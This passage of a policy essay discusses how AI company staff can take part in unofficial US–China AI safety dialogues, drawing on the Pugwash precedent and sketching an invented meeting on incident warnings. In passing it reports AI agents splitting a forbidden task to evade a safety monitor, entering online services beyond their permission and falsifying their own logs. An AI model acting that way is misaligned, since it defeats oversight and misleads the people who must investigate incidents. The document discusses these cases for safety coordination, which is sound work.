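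The opposite view is that close state ties make candour impossible. A Chinese employee may have to avoid admitting anything that could embarrass her company or country, while her American counterpart speculates freely about failures at their own company. If the Chinese side then reports everything to officials and the Americans report little, the exchange becomes an unequal negotiation. The Americans may not realise they are negotiating, and may offer compromises as private individuals but get official positions in return.

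### What happened at the Pugwash conferences

Starting in 1957, the Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Guest and colleagues note that the Soviet participants were closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs. The Communist Party's leadership approved the Soviet delegations. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash committee for much of the 1960s, was a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences and later chaired the parliament of the Russian republic.

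These connections did carry ideas to Moscow. At a conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic stations that could detect underground nuclear tests and reduce the need for foreign inspectors. Three months later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy.

The same letter showed how private conversations can mislead. Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, partly because unofficial remarks by Americans had led him to believe Washington would accept that number. Kennedy's government wanted at least seven. The two sides never settled the difference, and their 1963 treaty allowed underground tests to continue.

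Soviet scientists were less useful as independent critics. In 1964 American participants argued that missile defences would worsen the arms race, while their Soviet counterparts defended such systems. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who privately urged Soviet leaders in 1967 to accept a moratorium on missile defences, was not a Pugwash delegate. Yet the Soviet government changed its position, and in 1972 it signed a treaty with the United States limiting missile defences. Scholars disagree about how much Pugwash contributed, since the cost and poor performance of Soviet defences were also good reasons to change.

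Pugwash suggests that people who can't speak freely can still listen, understand a technical argument and take it home. It also supports the worry about unequal candour, because the Americans heard little of the disagreement inside the Soviet system. Persuasion took years, and AI developers may release several generations of models in that time.

The comparison with Soviet scientists at Pugwash fits the Beijing Academy better than it fits DeepSeek. Soviet participants mostly worked for state institutes, and the weapons they discussed belonged to the state. A DeepSeek engineer works for a private company that can change its own safety tests without waiting for a treaty, but that also has products to sell. Like Americans at Pugwash, Americans at an AI dialogue must ask whether their counterparts are repeating the official position, but they must also ask whether a Chinese engineer is protecting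 her company's market.

### Whether American staff represent Washington

Chinese participants could reasonably ask whom Anthropic's or OpenAI's staff represent. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic was the first developer to install its models on classified American networks, and the American and Chinese governments increasingly regard their AI companies as national assets, according to La Nación. Since April 2024 US government scientists have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon, according to Asia Society.

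The companies also cooperate with the US government outside these contracts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been "very good partners with the U.S. government" and that everything they had done was voluntary (quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). A Chinese engineer who heard an OpenAI researcher propose limits on open-weight models might suspect that the Treasury had suggested it.

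The US government can compel companies too, as it did with its June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. Under Section 702, a surveillance law, it can also secretly require American communications companies to help it collect foreigners' messages. Compulsory powers alone therefore do not show that Chinese staff are government representatives while American staff are private citizens.

The comparison is weaker when companies disagree with their governments. The Pentagon said it would remove Anthropic from government networks after a dispute about how officials could use its models, and Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in court. American executives regularly criticise officials by name, though this can have consequences. According to Asia Society, the White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April 2026, four days after he became head of the government's AI testing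 centre, because he had worked for the company. But an Anthropic employee can criticise American AI policy at a dialogue without expecting to lose permission to travel.

American private companies also have no counterpart to the party organisation, and most of their staff need no official approval to go abroad, though employees with security clearances are a partial exception. So a Chinese listener has good reason to ask what government work an American's employer does, but less reason to assume that officials have limited what she can say. More often, the risk is that she sincerely supports a policy that benefits both her company and Washington.

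### What a listener can reasonably infer

How much a listener can infer from a Chinese employee's statement depends on its subject. If an Alibaba engineer reports that a safety monitor missed agents dividing a forbidden task among themselves, a listener can treat the report much like one from a Google engineer. The engineer probably knows this first-hand, the report doesn't make Alibaba look good, and other developers can test their own monitors for the same weakness.

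A statement that matches official policy reveals much less about the speaker than one that departs from it. In May 2026, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively into risk-assessment, technology-review or compliance frameworks" designed by the United States alone (reported by AI Safety in China). If a DeepSeek engineer said the same, the listener would learn that the objection is widespread and that any joint test needs Chinese designers, but not whether the engineer personally wanted a joint test.

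A statement that departs from official policy is more informative, but it has several possible explanations. Suppose a Zhipu researcher says that developers should not publish the weights of any model that can hack as well as Mythos. La Nación reports that people in the American AI industry have been urging China to adopt that position and that Chinese officials remain sceptical. The researcher may disagree with the officials, her company may want to charge for its best model, or an official may want to see how Americans react. If people from several Chinese institutions raise the same idea in similar words, it is more likely that officials are testing the reaction, though the speakers may have read the same article.

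An engineer from a Chinese company may avoid a subject because of state-secrets law, her employment contract or a wish to travel again. Her silence is therefore weak evidence of what she thinks, and none of these reasons would mean that her company has something to hide.

Predictions about Beijing deserve the most caution. An engineer at a Chinese company may know how its regulator handled the last safety rule, but a former diplomat will usually have a better idea of what the Foreign Ministry would sign. The engineer's promises about her company also depend on officials, who can overrule it as they overruled Manus. An American should likewise say when she is guessing what Washington would accept, because her guess may reach Chinese officials as an offer.

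## Formats that let company staff take part under limits

A dialogue can get some company knowledge without inviting a current employee, or it can invite one and limit what she has a say in. Some subjects don't require company knowledge. In late April 2026, three Americans from policy organisations travelled to China to discuss loss of control. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, reported that they had found a basis for structured talks. None of them needed to work for a developer to learn whether Chinese experts shared their concern, and none did. But a meeting on how to report an incident needs someone who knows what a developer can find out on the first day of one.

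### Six ways to bring in company knowledge

The table compares six kinds of participant. The ratings are rough judgements, and an organiser should reconsider them for each person.

| Participant | Current knowledge | Influence inside the company | Conflict of interest | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current safety researchers | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Policy staff | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
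| Executives | Medium | High | High | High |
| Former employees | Medium, falling quickly | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Outside evaluators | Medium | Low | Low to medium | Medium |
| Industry bodies | Low | Medium | High | Medium |

Safety researchers know the most about recent failures, so they also have the most to lose from a careless answer. They can change how their own team works but rarely what the company does. Their salaries and shares give them a conflict of interest, though some have publicly taken positions that their leaders have not. In October 2025 a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the advocacy group behind the statement, counted six signatories among current staff at Anthropic,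 five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI. Nobody in those companies' leadership had signed. Fifteen signatories are too few to show what their thousands of colleagues think.

Policy staff know what their company has promised and who approves its decisions, but they usually know less about why an alarm failed. They are used to speaking in public without giving away secrets, so they face less legal risk. Their conflict of interest is greater because their job is to advance the company's position with governments. Some have worked for a government. Tarun Chhabra, now at Anthropic, helped lead the American delegation to the official talks in Geneva in 2024, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). Someone with that background can judge what Washington might accept, but Chinese participants could easily mistake their opinion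 for Washington's.

Executives can order changes, but they often own the most shares, and a promise between chief executives looks much more like an unlawful agreement than a remark between engineers does. Their ability to grant favours also attracts requests. They have other ways to reach governments. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the G7 countries brought AI executives to the leaders' table at their 2026 summit in Évian. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, attended the Trump–Xi summits in May and September.

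Chinese companies may be different in this respect. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the superintelligence statement, but the Future of Life Institute found no signatories at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. A Chinese founder may feel freer to speak about catastrophic risks than an engineer who needs permission to travel.

Former employees can criticise a company without risking their jobs, but their knowledge goes out of date quickly. An engineer who left OpenAI in April 2026 would have missed the agents' message board, which her colleagues noticed in late May. Former employees usually still have confidentiality duties, and they may still own shares. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away departing staff's vested equity if they criticised the company. It dropped those terms after press reports, but an organiser should still ask former employees of any developer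 what they have signed.

Outside evaluators, such as the METR and Redwood staff who investigated the Hugging Face attack, can have recent knowledge without working for a developer. Some have tested models from several companies and can compare them in ways no employee could. But they see only what a developer shows them, often under a confidentiality agreement, and an evaluator who embarrasses a company may not get access to its next model. At least one person who does similar work has attended a conference with Chinese researchers. Adam Gleave, the chief executive of FAR.AI, a non-profit that looks for weaknesses in AI models, is on the SCAI list for Singapore in 2025. Government testers have comparable knowledge, but their attendance would turn a Track II dialogue into a Track 1.5 one.

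Industry bodies can describe what several companies do without exposing any one of them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its Chinese counterpart, the AI Industry Alliance, organised the safety commitments that Chinese companies announced around January 2025. Each body could explain how its members carry out their commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees voluntary commitments as a possible route to an informal international consensus among companies. But both bodies know only what members tell them, and both have an interest in rules that suit the industry. The two also differ, since the American forum answers to its members while the Chinese alliance has close ties to the industry ministry.

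A current company researcher and an outside evaluator make a good pair. The researcher can explain a recent problem at the company, and the evaluator can say whether other developers have the same problem or whether the explanation sounds too convenient.

### Seven limits and how they fail

There is some precedent for giving companies a defined technical role. Euronews (2025) reported that representatives of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic attended the Singapore conference in April 2025. The conference published a list of research priorities rather than demands on governments. But it was a large international event, and the advice that Guest and colleagues give for small dialogues does not cover company lawyers, a register of participants' commercial interests or requests for business. An organiser who adopts rules on these would rely mostly on common sense.

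A narrow written agenda keeps a discussion of incident reports from becoming an argument about chips. MacCarthy and Schonander, who were advising on the official talks, would exclude export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. They want each side to share its methods without demanding anything in return. Hass said on the Brookings podcast that the two sides need to align their agendas and expectations before they meet.

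Participants can agree on an agenda but understand its terms differently. Kimmel points out that when Chinese and American officials talk about "controllability", they may mean protecting users or protecting their own technology from foreigners. Guest and colleagues recommend a shared glossary, which would help. The choice of questions also matters, because asking which areas of research companies are investing in could reveal what their models can do, as Guest and Williams warn.

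If a company clears material beforehand, its staff don't have to decide on the spot whether a fact is secret. Brookings sent participants a background guide before a July 2026 meeting of its Forum for Cooperation on AI, a series of international discussions under the Chatham House Rule. A paper like that gives a company's lawyers a specific text to review. But a company may clear only the facts that make it look good. If the organiser sends every company the same questions, each can at least see which ones the others left blank.

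Lawyers on call can tell an engineer whether she may answer a question, and can stop a conversation between rivals that has turned to launch dates, but anyone who has already heard a date will still know it. Because each company's lawyer works for that company, they may advise silence whenever there is doubt. The lawyers should probably wait nearby, since having them at the table would discourage everyone from speaking freely. At least one of them needs to know Chinese law.

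Participants should declare their interests so that listeners can judge their advice. A short form could ask about employers, shares, government work and research funding, and organisers and funders should fill it in too. Guest and colleagues note that the Pugwash conferences lost credibility in the United States because they took a lot of money from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman Americans saw as biased towards communism. The form is unreliable if people can't answer it truthfully. A Chinese engineer whom officials have told to report on the meeting probably can't disclose that, and her blank form could give the Americans false confidence.

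A ban on requests for model access, chips, investment or jobs is meant to prevent a repeat of the Singapore request for Mythos. Chinese access to the most capable American models has become "politically radioactive" in the United States, in the words of the consultant Paul Triolo (quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander). Even a polite request can therefore cause trouble for the person who hears it.

The ban is easy to enforce in meetings, where a facilitator can hear what people say, but very hard to enforce at the shared meals and excursions that Guest and colleagues recommend because informal contact builds trust. Someone can also send a request after the event. Staff should have a standard reply ready that asks the person to write to the company, and should tell both their employer and the organiser the same day, so that the company doesn't first hear of the request from the White House. The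 organiser also needs to name a contact for urgent security problems. Otherwise, the ban could stop a hospital's engineer from asking for help that everyone would want her to have.

Separate technical sessions let specialists talk without former diplomats turning each question into one about sovereignty. Guest and colleagues cite Peter Jones, an expert on Track II diplomacy, who suggested that Indian and Pakistani submariners might make progress where a larger group was stuck, because they trust people who have done the same work. That trust also makes leaks more likely. Guest and Williams warn that participants may deliberately reveal sensitive facts to build trust, and an engineer absorbed in a problem may do so by accident. An academic or evaluator should chair the session and write its summary, so that the former officials don't depend on a company's account.

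Under the last limit, company staff brief the other participants but do not draft recommendations. This keeps developers from writing rules for themselves, though it doesn't remove their influence. If only one person in the room understands the logs, the drafters will probably adopt her view of what is practical. Excluding staff from drafting also gives them less reason to argue for the recommendations at work. Guest and colleagues think dialogues work best when participants feel that they are "co-creating" the results. A reasonable compromise is to let staff correct factual errors in writing and to keep a record of their changes.

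### A two-day meeting on incident warnings

An unofficial meeting could usefully work on the planned US–China alert channel. A week after Bessent's November speech, public statements still did not specify what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

In this invented example, an American think tank and a Chinese university hold the meeting in Singapore, with a Singaporean in the chair. Each country provides six participants:

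- an engineer from a frontier developer who has investigated AI incidents
- an outside evaluator
- an academic who studies computer security
- a specialist who defends hospital networks
- a former diplomat
- a former official who has handled cyberattacks.

The organisers also bring a note-taker and interpreters who understand machine learning. Lawyers for the two companies and the organisers are on call.

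Two weeks before the meeting, everyone receives the agenda and two invented incidents. In one, an agent that an American company is testing gets into a Chinese hospital's server, and in the other the countries are reversed. Each engineer prepares a two-page note that her company has cleared. The note covers how soon an alarm would sound, which records the company keeps, how long staff would need to search them, who can stop the test and what the company could tell a government within a day.

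All twelve participants attend the first morning. They declare their interests, and the chair explains the ban on requests. The engineers present their notes and answer questions, and then the former officials describe how earlier hotlines worked or failed.

In the afternoon the four former officials meet on their own to discuss who should receive a warning. They can start from VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, in which Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks and thinks that news of any incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Meanwhile, the engineers and the other specialists go through made-up logs hour by hour to find the earliest point at which the developer could tell the hospital something useful. The logs should include some false entries, because OpenAI's agents falsified parts of the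 real record in July.

Everyone meets again on the second morning to decide how serious an incident must be before one side warns the other. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents entered four services besides Hugging Face. If one of those four had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have called for a warning, but Chan's probably would not.

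The engineers can help the group choose a threshold by estimating how many alerts each option would produce. Officials may stop reading the alerts if a low threshold produces too many, but a threshold that is too high may leave the hospital unaware of the agent until its systems fail.

They then rehearse a warning. One engineer reports what her company knows after six hours, and the former officials from the other country ask the questions a duty officer would ask. In one round, nobody replies, so that participants can practise for silence in a real incident. The Trivium China Podcast argues that China's handling of COVID-19 suggests Beijing would withhold information after a major AI incident. The American side should also play the silent party, since a company's lawyers or a government's intelligence officers might want to say nothing.

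The two engineers leave at lunchtime. The other ten draft a one-page warning form and a set of recommendations for each government. The form asks:

- what the agent entered, and when
- whether it is still active
- what the company does not yet know
- whom to call, and when the next update will come.

It leaves out how the agent was trained and any unrepaired flaw it used.

The recommendations need to begin with domestic measures. Triolo pointed out that each government would first have to require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents. Either government can do this without waiting for the other, which fits what Matt Sheehan of Carnegie calls "parallel" action. Before the meeting closes, the drafters send the engineers the factual passages to check.

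The organisers keep the agenda, the cleared notes, the engineers' corrections and a list of points on which the group disagreed. They also keep a private record of any requests for access or business. Nobody makes a transcript, and the notes don't attribute remarks to individuals. The organisers then publish the form and the recommendations with the names of participants who agree to be identified, and say that they have withheld other names. Guest and colleagues suggest this type of partial list as a compromise between credibility and privacy. They do not think organisers could or should hide the participants from governments.

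A weakness of the plan is that it includes only one developer from each country. Another company might keep worse records or take three times as long to search them. Inviting four companies would give more representative results, but it would also bring domestic rivals together and require much more legal supervision.

### If Chinese companies decline to come

Chinese companies might turn down the invitation because they see no benefit, or because officials won't let their engineers travel. The American engineer would then be the only company employee in the room, explaining her employer's weaknesses to people who could offer nothing comparable about a Chinese developer.

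The organisers could give the empty seat to a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory both trains models and tests them for extreme risks, so he could talk from experience about an agent that misbehaves during an evaluation, though he could not say how quickly Alibaba would search its records or whom DeepSeek would call if an incident happened at night.

The American engineer should also have a smaller role. She could present her cleared note on the first morning, answer questions and leave before the technical session, where the American evaluator would take over her part. Her company would reveal less, and with only one developer present, most of the competition-law risk would disappear. The group would lose her estimate of how many alerts each threshold would produce, unless she included it in the note.

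The organisers should keep the incident in which a Chinese agent enters an American hospital, because leaving it out would suggest that only American companies have accidents. If nobody knows what the Chinese developer would do at some point, the drafters should label the gap. They can then ask Chinese companies about it in writing, directly or through the AI Industry Alliance. A written reply requires no travel permit and gives the company time to get approval, though answers that come through the alliance may reflect what the ministry wants foreigners to hear.

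The organisers shouldn't abandon the format after one refusal. Hass said that in seven years of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, some meetings seemed to achieve nothing before progress came in sudden steps. But an American company can't be expected to keep answering questions that no Chinese company will answer. If Chinese developers ignore the written questions and decline a second invitation, the organisers should stop inviting the American engineer and continue with evaluators and academics from both countries.
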